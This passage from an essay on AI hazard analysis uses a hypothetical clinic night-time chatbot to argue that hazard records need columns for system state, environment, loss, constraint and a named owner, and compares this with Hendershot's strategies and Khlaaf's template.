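Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that advises patients at night. The system includes the chatbot, the staff on call and the rules for passing a patient from one to the other, while the patients are part of the environment. The table shows one row of the record vertically and compares it with a list that contains only sources.

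| Column | Combined record | Source-only list |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A language model that can give false reassurance in fluent, confident language | The same |
| System state | The chatbot has told a patient who needs emergency care to wait until morning, and no member of staff has corrected this | Empty |
| Environmental condition | The patient is alone, trusts the advice and gets worse quickly | Empty |
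| Loss | The patient dies or suffers lasting injury | Empty, or a general phrase such as "harm to users" |
| Constraint | The chatbot must ask about every symptom on the clinic's emergency list before it advises waiting, and must not advise waiting if the patient reports one. If it does so anyway, staff must find out and call the patient within ten minutes | Empty |
| Owner | The clinic's medical director, who can switch the chatbot off | Empty |

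The state has to be this specific because the chatbot's job includes telling some patients to wait. "The chatbot gives advice" would be too broad, just as "aircraft in flight" is. The constraint requires the chatbot to ask about symptoms because patients may not mention them. If it only had to respond to reported symptoms, it could obey the constraint and still tell someone who hadn't mentioned their chest pain to rest.

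With only the source column, the clinic might buy a more accurate model or print a warning on the screen. Both could help, but nobody would know whom to call, how quickly, or who should arrange the call. The ten-minute limit comes from the state column, because staff can act in the time between the chatbot's bad advice and the harm to the patient.

The source column is still useful. This clinic can't filter out medical knowledge, but it can use Hendershot's other strategies. It could simplify the chatbot's job so that it books appointments and passes every question about symptoms to a nurse. The chatbot would then give no advice about waiting, whatever the model's faults. Patients might have to wait for the nurse, and that wait would need its own row. A capability threshold also fits naturally in the source column, because a developer can measure a model before knowing about the clinic.

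Several sources can lead to the same state. For example, the clinic's medical guidelines may be out of date, or a manager may have told the chatbot's designers to reduce the number of calls to staff. It is therefore better to give each state one row that lists all its sources, so that nobody counts the same death more than once.

Khlaaf's template comes close to this record. It has columns for a hazard's source, description, triggering event, effects and recommended mitigations, as well as her five headings for the operating domain. But it has no column for an owner, and its "hazard description" column can hold either a cause or a state. The template would become the combined record if that column had to describe a state of the whole system and each row ended with the owner's name.

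A developer can't complete most of these rows, but it can fill in the source and some of the environmental conditions, then pass the record to the clinic with the other cells blank. The clinic would at least see what work remained. In Anthropic's tests, the "owner" cell for the constraint "no outside access" would apparently have been empty.
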